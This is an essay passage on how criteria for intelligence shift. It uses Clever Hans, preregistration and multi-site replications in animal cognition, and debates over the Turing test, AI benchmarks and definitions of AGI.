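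Cases like Hans are a good reason to look for simple explanations, and Morgan's canon already seemed to require it. This rule, named after the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, is usually taken to mean that when several explanations fit an animal's behaviour, researchers should choose the one that involves the lowest mental faculties. In practice, this has often made associative learning the default.

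*Animal minds*, by Thornton, Clayton and Grodzinski, defends trying explanations based on associative learning first, partly by drawing on Heyes. Associative learning occurs throughout the animal kingdom and produces complicated behaviour in people as well. Researchers can also derive testable predictions from its explicit theories. Heyes complains that researchers often skip this step and go straight to "super-cognitive" explanations, based on intuitions about how people solve problems. The paper adds that an animal can learn a new rule during a test designed to exclude simple rules, and so get nine trials out of ten right.

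These are good reasons to take associative learning seriously, but they do not show that researchers should prefer it whenever another explanation fits the evidence equally well. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that simplicity supports an explanation only under background assumptions that differ from case to case. He also points out that if two related species behave alike and researchers know the mechanism in one, that is evidence that the other has the same mechanism. For chimpanzees and humans, that argument can favour the richer explanation.

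Simon Fitzpatrick rejects Morgan's canon if it means a "blanket bias" towards explanations that cite lower faculties. He and Grant Goodrich also argue that Morgan never meant it as a rule about simplicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they read Morgan as saying that higher faculties evolved from lower ones and should therefore be rarer. This version is easier to defend because it is a claim about how common different abilities are, which we can revise in light of evidence.

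Researchers often call associative learning the "null hypothesis", but William Bausman and Marta Halina regard it as a pseudo-null. In statistics, the null hypothesis is that a difference is due to chance variation, and researchers can calculate how often chance would produce a difference that large. The associative explanation "the bird learned to avoid the black disc" is a claim about what caused the bird's behaviour, just as "the bird understood the trap" is. No similar calculation justifies favouring it by default, so its supporters need evidence for it too.

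A default explanation can also expand to cover almost any result. Halina (2022), in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, discusses an experiment in which seven of eight rooks learned to get food out of a tube with a trap in it, then succeeded with a second design. They might have been avoiding a black disc, so Amanda Seed and her colleagues gave them two more tubes that no single visual rule would solve. One rook, Guillem, solved both. Halina argues that a more powerful kind of associative learning, which some biologists attribute to almost all vertebrates, could explain even this. Researchers who treat associative learning as the default would then have to exclude this kind too, and Halina thinks they should stop treating it as the default.

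Criteria can keep moving without anyone acting in bad faith. Barton and Barrett (2025) write in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that the goalposts for showing that an animal uses mental representations seem to be "perpetually in motion", because it seems impossible to rule out every alternative explanation. A default explanation is more useful as an initial estimate of what is likely, provided its supporters say what evidence would change their minds.

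### Which humans are the standard?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that critics often judge animals by the standard of human abilities but exaggerate those abilities, a tendency he calls "anthropofabulation." A critic who demands that an ape work out what others see without using any learned cues is asking for something that people may rarely do.

Pfungst's laboratory work illustrates how poorly people can know their own minds. He took the horse's place and asked people to think of one of four words. While guessing, he made a different arm movement for each word, and they soon began, without realising it, to make small matching head movements. He then guessed every word correctly in two series of tests with two of these people. Even a psychologist trained to observe his own thoughts could not work out how Pfungst did it.

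Flattering assumptions about people can also influence which abilities count as signs of intelligence. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, recount that learning stopped counting as a mark of intelligence after researchers found that honeybees learn very quickly. They quote Chittka and colleagues, who accept that there may be good reasons to separate learning speed from intelligence, but say that humans' failure to rank first is not one of them. Researchers can easily check any new criterion by giving ordinary people the same test under the same conditions.

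### How much is a pass worth?

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows why discovering a shortcut matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an animal has some ability. Animals with the ability pass the test 90% of the time, and animals without it pass 10% of the time. Among 1,000 such animals, 100 have the ability, and 90 of these pass. Of the 900 without it, another 90 pass. Half of the animals that pass have the ability, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to 50%.

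Now suppose that someone discovers a shortcut that lets 60% of the animals without the ability pass. Hans's shortcut was watching the questioner's head, and an AI system might have seen the test questions in its training data. The number of false passes rises from 90 to 540, so only 90 of 630 passes, or about 14%, come from animals with the ability. The animal's score hasn't changed, but we have learned that it is much weaker evidence. Someone who merely dislikes the result hasn't learned this and should still put the probability that the animal has the ability at 50%.

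A critic may only suspect a shortcut. If there is a 10% chance that it exists, the probability falls from 50% to 40%. If there is a 50% chance, it falls to 22%. An objection with little evidence behind it should therefore have some effect, but less than a demonstration.

People can also reasonably start with different estimates. Someone who thought beforehand that there was only a 1% chance the ability was present should move to about 8% after the original pass, and can fairly remain unconvinced. Someone who started at 10% but lowers that starting estimate to 1% after hearing the result also ends up at about 8%, but without justification.

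When critics find a shortcut, the natural response is a new test that rules it out. If the new test has the original pass rates, and luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other, a second pass raises the probability that the subject has the ability from 14% to 60%. A critic who lowers the value of a pass should therefore also say what further result would raise that probability again.

Sometimes researchers discover that a test was too hard. One task requires an animal to stop searching where it previously found food and look in a new hiding place. Bastos and Taylor (2020) report in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* that New Caledonian crows did badly until they had practised following human hands, and then did about as well as great apes. The early failures were weak evidence that the crows lacked self-control, so making the task easier for them was as justified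 as making Hans's test harder.

### Choosing the definition afterwards

People who want to credit a subject with an ability can abuse revisions too. Suppose there are six definitions of the ability, and a subject without it has a 10% chance of passing the test for each. If the tests are independent, the subject has a 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, chance of passing at least one. Someone who waits for the results and then chooses a definition the subject met will wrongly credit such subjects with the ability almost half the time.

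A pass chosen this way raises the same 10% starting probability to only about 19%, rather than 50%. Real definitions usually overlap, which makes the problem less severe. But if they were independent, each test would need a false-pass rate of about 1.7% to keep the overall risk of a false pass at 10%.

Hans's supporters had many abilities to choose from. When Pfungst tested the horse's knowledge of the calendar, Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, much better than he did at reading. A horse that tapped a number from one to seven at random would do at least this well about 13% of the time. The horse's keeper was also present and knew the answers to those four, which explains the result better than luck does. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, the keeper and the horse both failed.

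Von Osten also counted doubtful trials as trials without vision. The first blinders were too small, and Hans kept trying to peer round them. In the 25 trials where he clearly could not see the questioner, he got 24% right. In another 39, nobody could be sure what he had seen, and he got 72% right. Including those 39 raises the success rate without vision from 24% to about 53%.

### New predictions or mere protection?

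The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging revisions by what they lead to. In 1970, he argued that scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one bad result. They keep its central claim and adjust the assumptions around it, often rightly. He called a series of adjustments progressive if it predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true, and degenerating if it only explained away known results.

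Pfungst's explanation of Hans was progressive in this sense. If Hans was watching people's movements, he should do worse from further away. Hans was accurate up to three and a half metres and gave no correct answers beyond four and a half. Pfungst also found that Hans tapped faster when the questioner leaned further forward. Pfungst tested this by leaning further forward halfway through a count of 20, and Hans sped up in 31 of 34 trials. Spectators had taken Hans's faster tapping for large numbers as a sign of intelligence, but von Osten leaned further forward when he asked for a large number.

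Von Osten's theory was wrong, but it was fair to test because it too made predictions. He believed that Hans could hear questions people spoke only inwardly, so Hans should fail when something blocked the sound. In von Osten's own demonstrations, Hans got 19 of 20 such trials wrong. But when Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans was sometimes right when he supposedly could not hear, and he did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all.

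Stumpf expected a less useful defence, that Hans used to think but the experiments had spoiled him. Hans still answered von Osten's questions as well as ever, so a defender would also have to claim that he now answered them in a different way. Nobody could check that claim, and it led to no new experiment.

Later disputes contain similar moves. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers complain that people who think apes follow behaviour rules can "predict" a new finding only after it appears, by adding another rule. Researchers on the other side have blamed apes' failures on unnatural tasks. That explanation is reasonable if they then predict which tasks the apes will pass, but much less reasonable if they give it after every failure.

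Lakatos set no time limit for predictions, so a stubborn defender can always promise that they are coming. His distinction is therefore more helpful for judging a long record than one reply to one experiment.

### What should the mistakes look like?

A critic can make a revision checkable straight away by predicting which mistakes the subject should make if the simpler explanation is correct. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022) recommend this as an alternative to success tests in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*. Many mental processes can produce the same solution, but they tend to produce different errors, limits and biases.

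Hans's mistakes fit Pfungst's explanation well. With a practised questioner, he was seldom more than one tap out, as would be expected if he was waiting for a signal that sometimes came early or late. If the signal came when he was already lowering his foot for another tap, he pulled the foot back, which looked to spectators as if he had caught his own mistake.

*Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) describes a signature test designed to distinguish between two explanations of the same success. New Caledonian crows that have triggered a platform by pushing it with their beaks will drop stones on it once it is out of reach. They may understand that the platform needs enough force, or only that something has to touch it. A crow that thinks only about contact should have no preference for heavy objects. In 2016, Neilands and colleagues offered crows a choice between heavy objects, which would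 trigger the platform, and very light ones, which would not. None of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy ones.

This is good evidence that the crows were not thinking about force in that task, but it does not show that they never do. Taylor is cautious about this because crows in a later study could judge an object's weight by watching it move in the wind. An animal may make an error for reasons other than the one under test. When Seed and her colleagues looked closely at chimpanzees that had failed to tell a broken tool from a whole one, they traced the failures to memory and attention, not to an inability to represent whether the parts were connected.

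Researchers can reduce this problem by predicting a whole pattern of choices. Thornton and colleagues describe how Chappell and Hawes gave orangutans 64 trials with a four-trap version of the tube and wrote out several plans that an ape might be following. They simulated how each plan would do on every trial, then compared the results with what the orangutans did. A sceptic could still invent another plan, but it would have to explain the failures as well as the successes, and the failures can be harder to explain. Halina notes that powerful associative learning easily explains Guillem's success, and that the puzzle is why the other six rooks failed.

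### Five questions about a revision

Anyone who wants to know whether a change of criterion is fair can ask:

1. Would the reason for the change have counted before the result?
2. Is there evidence that this subject could have passed without the ability?
3. Is the new criterion a better test of the same ability, or a test of a greater one?
4. Would people who have the ability meet it?
5. What result would show that the person making the change is wrong?

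Two of the people who proposed the Winograd questions also co-wrote the 2022 review of them. They had meant the questions to be impossible to answer from word statistics, so they would hardly have wanted to credit a program that succeeded that way. The reason for discounting the later scores would therefore have been valid before the results were known.

The evidence that programs used shortcuts is more mixed. AI systems often exploit unintended associations in a test and give "the right answer for the wrong reason", as Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. But a program also did well on WinoGrande, the larger set filtered to remove surface cues, so those cues cannot fully explain the programs' success.

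The reviewers also objected that the questions covered too few domains, but this was just as true in 2012. It is a good reason to say that the proposers expected too much of their test, but it is not evidence that a program answered the existing questions without understanding them. A new test that required competence in every domain would also exclude most people.

WinoGrande made the sceptics' view testable, because programs that depended on those surface cues should have done badly without them. A program did well anyway, so anyone who still thinks the programs lack common sense needs another prediction, preferably about which mistakes the programs will make on questions that people find easy.

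## What does preregistration fix, and what does it leave open?

Sceptics and defenders both gain credibility by predicting a result rather than explaining it afterwards, but only if readers can tell that the prediction came first. Researchers can show this by preregistering a study, which means posting a dated public record of their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see any data. For a registered report, journal reviewers also assess the plan before the experiment starts. If they approve it, the editor agrees in principle to publish the results whatever they turn out to be.

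In a good plan, researchers settle several choices that they could otherwise make while looking at the data. They name the main outcome measure, which would have prevented the doubt over the two measures in the barrier experiment with apes. They state which subjects they will exclude, a decision that mattered when the wrasse team left out the four fish with marks on their heads. They also decide when to stop testing animals. If there is no real effect, someone who checks for one after every tenth animal, and stops at the first significant result or at fifty animals, will get a significant result about 14% of the time rather than 5%. Finally, they specify the statistical analysis. Researchers may still depart from the plan, but readers can see when they do.

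### Why animal researchers wanted it

In 2016 the journal *Animal Behavior and Cognition* began inviting registered reports. *Announcing Preregistered Reports* (Vonk and Krause, 2018) explains that animals cannot say how they reached a decision, so researchers can often choose the most exciting interpretation of what the animals did. Journals and reporters are drawn to exciting findings, and failures to repeat those findings are hard to publish. The journal's first registered report was a negative result on how rhesus monkeys choose between computer tasks. The team had added an unplanned experiment and labelled it as unplanned in the paper.

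Publishing only positive results makes effects look larger than they are, even if every researcher is honest. A small study can easily overestimate or underestimate an effect, and the overestimates are more likely to reach statistical significance. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, simulated 40,000 experiments, each comparing two groups of ten animals. A quarter of the experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a quarter had a 50% chance and a quarter had a 20% chance. The last quarter had no real difference to detect, so 5% of those came out significant by chance. If journals published only the 15,471 significant results, exact repeats would succeed about 60% of the time.

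Real studies may do worse. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues reanalysed 28 papers that had pooled earlier results on animal learning, memory and decision-making. After they corrected for signs of selective publication, the average study had a 9% chance of detecting the effect it tested for, down from 17%. A statistically significant result would exaggerate the true effect nearly eightfold on average, and about one in ten would point in the wrong direction. After the correction, 18 of the 31 pooled effects that had been significant no longer were.

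These figures depend on the correction and assume that every study tested for the average effect in its area. A study of an unusually strong effect would have a better than 9% chance of detecting it. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most studies would fail to detect the effect they tested for.

Low power therefore makes negative results unreliable too, but researchers often report them as if they showed that there was no effect. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 200 articles with non-significant findings. Of the titles that mentioned such a finding, 84% stated that there was no effect, as did 64% of the abstracts and 41% of the results sections. A study with little chance of detecting an ability can thus be treated as evidence that the animal lacks it.

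### Many primates

Few laboratories have enough animals to fix this alone, so researchers have begun to pool them. In its first study, a group called ManyPrimates gave the same short-term memory task to 176 primates of 12 species. Each animal had to wait 0, 15 or 30 seconds before choosing where to look for hidden food. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton point out that the 12 chimpanzees at one research centre greatly outperformed the 12 at Edinburgh Zoo. The chimpanzees still varied little compared with the differences between species, but ManyPrimates could only know this because it had tested them at more than one site.

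Most comparisons of species lack this safeguard. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021), in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*, re-examined a task in which animals must reach round a transparent cylinder to get food. Squirrel monkeys had a median score of 5% in Kyoto and 60% in St Andrews. If the Kyoto animals had belonged to another species, researchers would probably have reported a species difference. Preregistering the comparison would not have prevented this mistake, which comes from the choice of animals to test.

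### Do dogs understand pointing?

In the registered report *ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023), the ManyDogs consortium asked whether dogs treat pointing as communication or have merely learned to associate human hands with food. An experimenter hid food under one of two cups, then pointed across her body at the correct cup for two seconds. In eight trials she first made eye contact and spoke to the dog in a high-pitched voice, and in another eight she looked down and cleared her throat. The researchers predicted that dogs would do better than chance only after eye contact and speech. They also wrote in advance that finding no difference could suggest that dogs had learned to associate pointing with food.

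Preregistration does not guarantee that a result will replicate elsewhere. In a preregistered pilot in Vienna, 61 dogs chose the correct cup 60% of the time after eye contact and speech, and 53% of the time without them, a significant difference. The main study, also preregistered, tested 704 dogs at twenty sites and included 455 of them in the analysis. These dogs chose correctly 53% of the time after eye contact and speech, and 52% of the time without them. Both figures are significantly above chance, but over eight trials 53% is only about a quarter of a correct choice more than guessing would produce.

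The team then set aside the interpretation it had planned for a null result. It argued that finding no difference between the conditions means little when dogs hardly follow the pointing in either one, and that dogs that had learned to associate pointing with food should have followed it more. This is a fair argument, since anyone would have agreed beforehand that comparing two ways of pointing requires dogs that follow pointing. But the team had not specified in its plan how often dogs must follow it for the comparison to count.

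People can still disagree about why the dogs did so badly. In two earlier studies, with 15 and 46 dogs, the dogs followed a similar gesture about 70% of the time, even though the experimenter pointed from further away and for only one second. Either those results were inflated or something about the new procedure put dogs off. The ManyDogs Project told the public in its *ManyDogs Newsletter* (2024) that dogs can and do follow points, but that some gestures work better than others. The evidence that dogs follow points well comes mostly from the earlier studies, which are in doubt. The project also cites a survey in which 44% of registered reports had positive results, compared with 96% of standard papers. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for claims they already doubt.

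The plan also exposed a mistake that could have let handlers cue the dogs, the kind of problem Pfungst had found with Clever Hans. Handlers were supposed to close their eyes while the experimenter hid the food and pointed, but at 12 of the 20 sites they kept them open. At eight sites, some handlers saw where the food was. Dogs at those sites did no better than the others, so cues from handlers probably didn't affect the result.

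### The bear and the mouse

Eye-tracking studies had suggested that toddlers can anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. The King Kong experiments with apes used the same general method. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) failed to reproduce one of the most influential results with toddlers. It concluded that the original procedure does not reliably lead two-year-olds to anticipate actions at all, and so cannot test what they know about beliefs.

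A consortium called ManyBabies 2 therefore began with an easier question and has not yet tested false beliefs. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) asked whether viewers distinguish between someone who knows where an object is and someone who doesn't. They analysed data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In their cartoon, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs through a forked tunnel, hides in a box at one exit, and then moves to a box at the other. The bear either sees the mouse move or is away the whole time. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds. Viewers who keep track of what the bear knows should look at the mouse's exit more when the bear saw the mouse move than when it was away.

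Zimmer (2025) reproduces the full manuscript in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. The team had set in advance two measures of looking, the rule for excluding trials, a minimum of 300 participants in each age group, and how strong the statistical evidence had to be. The table gives the statistical model's estimates for one of these measures, the share of looking time directed at the mouse's exit rather than the other one.

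| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as predicted, but the toddlers did the opposite. The evidence for the toddlers' reversal was strong in their looking time but weak in which exit they looked at first.

Before collecting the data, the team had written that a positive result would show that viewers spontaneously keep track of what others know. A negative result would not support a firm conclusion, because the cartoon was more complicated than necessary in order to match a later experiment on false beliefs. The team had not said what a reversal would mean. Afterwards, the researchers offered several explanations for it, which they called speculation. The toddlers may have lost track of a complicated story, or they may have understood that the bear was ignorant and expected the mouse to signal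 to the bear so that the game could go on. On the first explanation, toddlers understand less than the researchers predicted, and on the second they understand more.

### Preregistering the interpretation

Preregistering a prediction commits researchers to an analysis, but it seldom establishes what they can conclude if the animal passes the test. Most of the arguments over wrasse, jays and apes were about what passing showed. If Kohda's team had preregistered throat-scraping as its measure in 2019, de Waal could still have objected that the fish might feel the mark and that fish scrape themselves anyway. Farrar and colleagues also argued in 2021 that many theories in animal cognition are so vague that they can accommodate nearly any result.

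Researchers could preregister their interpretation too. The record would need to state:

1. the claim under test, and which animals it covers
2. what must happen for the test to count at all
3. what each possible result would mean, including an unclear one and a reversal
4. which other explanations would survive a pass, and what would test them
5. how far a pass or a failure should change a reader's estimate that the ability is present
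6. who the adjudicator is, meaning the person or body that decides whether the subject has met the criterion.

The first item matters because a failure can count against a broad claim without counting against a narrow one. One team found that older Barbary macaques in an outdoor park interacted less with new objects, and concluded that monkeys lose interest in the non-social world as they age. Another team found no significant age-related decline over two minutes in 243 caged rhesus macaques. That result is evidence against the claim about monkeys in general, but only weak evidence about Barbary macaques living in groups.

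For the second item, the ManyDogs plan could have counted the comparison only if dogs chose the correct cup at least 60% of the time after eye contact. The result would then have been "no verdict" under a rule stated in advance. ManyBabies 2 did include such a check. It first confirmed that toddlers and adults anticipated where the bear would go in simpler scenes, so a general failure to anticipate cannot explain the toddlers' results.

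The fifth item would bind critics as well as enthusiasts. Someone who writes beforehand that a pass would raise their estimate from 10% to 50% cannot later call the same pass worthless without giving a new reason, such as evidence of a shortcut. Heyes came close to making this kind of commitment in 1998, when she wrote that a pass on her goggles test would be a small step forward. Naming an adjudicator is less common in science than in betting, including bets about AI, where the loser has to pay.

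A preregistration could not list every objection in advance. Pfungst's discovery about Hans would have been a good reason to overrule any interpretation von Osten had registered. Preregistration would still help, because readers could see which conclusions had changed and ask for the evidence behind the change.

### Rivals who agree on the test

A preregistered interpretation binds only the people who sign it. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each side predicts. The ManyBabies 2 team calls its project one, and it includes researchers who ran the original toddler studies and others whose replications failed, so neither side can easily dismiss the procedure as the work of opponents. But the agreement covered the method and analysis much more fully than the meaning of a negative result, so nobody had to concede anything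 when the toddlers did the opposite of what the team predicted.

A larger collaboration tested two theories of human consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when their brains broadcast information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex plays a major part in this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole, and its supporters expect the important activity towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped to choose the experiments and registered conflicting predictions. The Cogitate Consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

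Both theories made some predictions that the results did not support. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but the researchers mostly did not find the second burst. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw the image, but the researchers did not find this.

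The results did not end the dispute. In 2023, after the consortium had announced its first findings, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the predictions tested came from particular theorists and did not follow from the theory's central ideas. If that is right, the results would be weak evidence about the theory whether or not the predictions succeeded. Rivals therefore need to agree in advance on both the prediction and why the theory requires it.

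Animal researchers have tried smaller versions, such as the crows' spoon test and the coloured-shapes control for the King Kong study. In both cases a critic had a chance to object while the researchers could still change the experiment.

### Rare animals and unplanned findings

Some researchers study animals that few others have. The Cambridge laboratory no longer keeps the scrub-jays whose food-hiding it used to study, and in 2020 Farrar and colleagues knew of only one other laboratory publishing on this behavior in the species. A team with seven birds can still preregister, and it can often learn more from each bird by running more trials. Farrar's team simulated an experiment in which seven rooks looked slightly longer at pictures of impossible events than possible ones. With one trial of each kind per bird, 32% of the simulated experiments showed an effect in the wrong direction. With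 100 trials of each kind per bird, the experiment detected the effect very reliably.

But more trials would ruin some tests. Clayton and Dickinson had to remove all the food from the trays before their jays searched, and a jay that repeatedly found no food would learn that searching is pointless. In such cases researchers may have to accept a result that is hard to repeat and say how uncertain it is.

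Strict plans could also discourage exploration, which would be a serious loss in a field where animals often do things nobody expected. Nobody had planned the videotape analysis that overturned the case for Nim's grammar, for example. Preregistration allows such work as long as researchers label it as exploratory. The ManyBabies 2 team made an unplanned count of how often viewers looked back and forth between the bear and the mouse. Adults did this more when the bear was watching the mouse move, but toddlers showed no reliable difference. This suggests that toddlers may not have been checking what the bear could see, which a new experiment can test.

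A more basic objection is that exact replication may be impossible. Animals differ between sites, and their behaviour changes with age and season, so a failed replication may only show that the two groups of animals behaved differently. Farrar's team accepts this and concludes that one small replication can rarely refute a claim. It recommends estimating how much animals of the same species vary from site to site, so that researchers can tell when a difference between two studies is surprising.

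A field could also require stronger evidence for publication, for instance by lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 or 0.001. Farrar and his co-authors doubt this would be worthwhile where animals are scarce. It would reduce false positives, but studies that already miss most real effects would miss even more.

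## How have the criteria for general machine intelligence moved?

Claims about general machine intelligence seldom come with a preregistered plan. But many of the people who make or dispute them have published their views for years, so we can often compare what they said before a machine met a criterion with what they said afterwards.

### Turing's game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing opened his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He considered this question too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game now known as the Turing test. He gave no numerical pass mark, but he predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning.

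Other people later used that forecast as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed, because 33% of the judges took it for a human. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in The New Yorker that the test was too easy to game. He suggested asking a machine to watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it.

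In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported two much more careful, preregistered Turing tests, one with students and one with people recruited online. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and 36% of the time without that instruction. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

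GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing had forecast, since its judges were right only 27% of the time. But ELIZA's score suggests that five minutes with an untrained judge is an easy test, and the effect of the persona suggests that judges rely heavily on manner. The result is good evidence that a model can imitate a person in a short chat, but much weaker evidence that it can do most of what people do. Jones and Bergen treated the result as one piece of evidence about intelligence among many. Marcus could discount it without changing his position, because he had rejected the test eleven years earlier.

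### Hofstadter's chess prediction

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said a machine could play chess well without deep thinking, much as people can fly without flapping wings.

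Hofstadter changed his criterion because a machine had met it, or was about to, but he had a good reason. He had predicted that only a generally intelligent system could play chess that well. Deep Blue did so by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. Anyone in 1979 would have agreed that such a machine would disprove the prediction. To keep it, Hofstadter would have had to call Deep Blue generally intelligent, which would have been absurd.

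The same book describes what people now call the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." People usually quote the line as a complaint about prejudice, but the same pattern would appear if people kept discovering, as Hofstadter did, that tasks need less intelligence than they had thought.

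That defence was easier to make when each success came from a separate program with a single skill. Now one model can pass a bar exam, write software and hold a conversation. A critic can still look for a shortcut behind each result, but must also explain why one system has found so many. Hofstadter seems to have noticed this change. In 2023 he told an interviewer that recent AI systems were undermining some of his core beliefs, including that machines were very far from rivalling human thought.

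### Where the term AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. It caught on only after the researcher Shane Legg independently suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title in the early 2000s. According to Scientific American, the idea of AGI emerged because people kept raising the standard for intelligence after each success. Melanie Mitchell gives a different account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, saying that researchers adopted the term because they thought projects like Deep Blue had moved away from the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines.

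Mitchell's account fits the dates better, since Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, was already talking about general intelligence in 1970. But people also used the word polemically. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative" used to dismiss everyone working on narrower problems.

The definitions have differed in the range of tasks they cover and the level of performance they require. The last row comes from an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, transcribed by Versolexis.

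| Who | Range of tasks | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1970 | Includes reading Shakespeare, greasing a car and office politics | An average person |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence | Rivals or surpasses the human brain |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than people |
| Brockman, before Astra | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer | Able to do it |

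Physical tasks such as greasing a car are no longer part of the criteria. Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. People who complain about moved goalposts rarely mention that this change made the criterion easier to meet, and that it was made because machines were failing.

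One can defend leaving out physical work by arguing that a paralysed person is no less intelligent for being unable to grease a car, though the same argument would have applied in 1970. It does not justify keeping the old conclusions about work and the economy. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that he still used the company's early definition, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He considered leaving out physical work a major concession.

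The level of ability required for AGI has tended to rise. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or ask whether the system is conscious. Goertzel and other pioneers expected machines to surpass people eventually, but they treated that as a later stage. Some of this confusion is older, though. Gubrud wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence" and wanted it to rival or surpass the brain. OpenAI's charter has set a standard of better-than-human performance since 2018, so people who hold the company to that standard are not raising it.

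### Did AGI arrive in 2023?

Agüera y Arcas thinks machines already have general intelligence. In an October 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the best language models of the day were AGI, despite their many flaws, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was weak by later standards but could be programmed for almost any calculation.

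Agüera y Arcas has not changed his position since. In September 2026 he told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that predicting the next word of a text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Musser points out that language and reasoning are separable in people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do maths or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models.

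His reply may be right about how the models work. But being able to ask a model for anything doesn't guarantee a competent answer, and he sets no minimum level of competence. He and Norvig also chose their criterion after the models existed, which makes it easier to find one that the models meet. In their favour, they kept the pioneers' contrast between general and narrow systems and gave reasons that others could dispute.

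### Learning on the job

Other people responded to better models by adding requirements. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AGI was further off than many people thought, because models don't learn on the job. A new employee becomes useful over months by remembering feedback and practising, whereas a model retains little from one session to the next. Karpathy made the same objection and added one about reliability, based on his years working on self-driving cars. He said that each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as reaching 90% did.

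In December 2025 Patel defended changing the criteria for AGI. He wrote that AI systems had overcome several obstacles he once thought were the last, and had in many ways surpassed what he would previously have called AGI. Yet AI companies were not earning the trillions he would expect if their models could do most office work, so he concluded that his old definition had been too narrow.

Patel also changed his criterion and said why. He wanted to know when machines could do people's jobs, and he had treated abilities such as reasoning as signs that they soon would. If machines gain those abilities and people still do the jobs, he should trust the signs less. Low revenue is weaker evidence than he suggests, because companies can be slow to adopt something that works. If his revised view is right, a model that learned on the job should be able to replace many more workers. If such a model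 can't, he will have to find another missing ability, and his explanation will look less convincing.

In 1950 Turing listed things that people said a machine would never do, including learning from experience and doing something really new. Someone who asks for learning or originality now may therefore be repeating an old criterion, though this does not excuse a person who had earlier accepted a weaker one.

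Musser reports that Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, wants a system that learns and reasons much better than people do while being more compact and having read far less. This is an interesting research goal, but every human would fail it if it were used as a test of human-level intelligence.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

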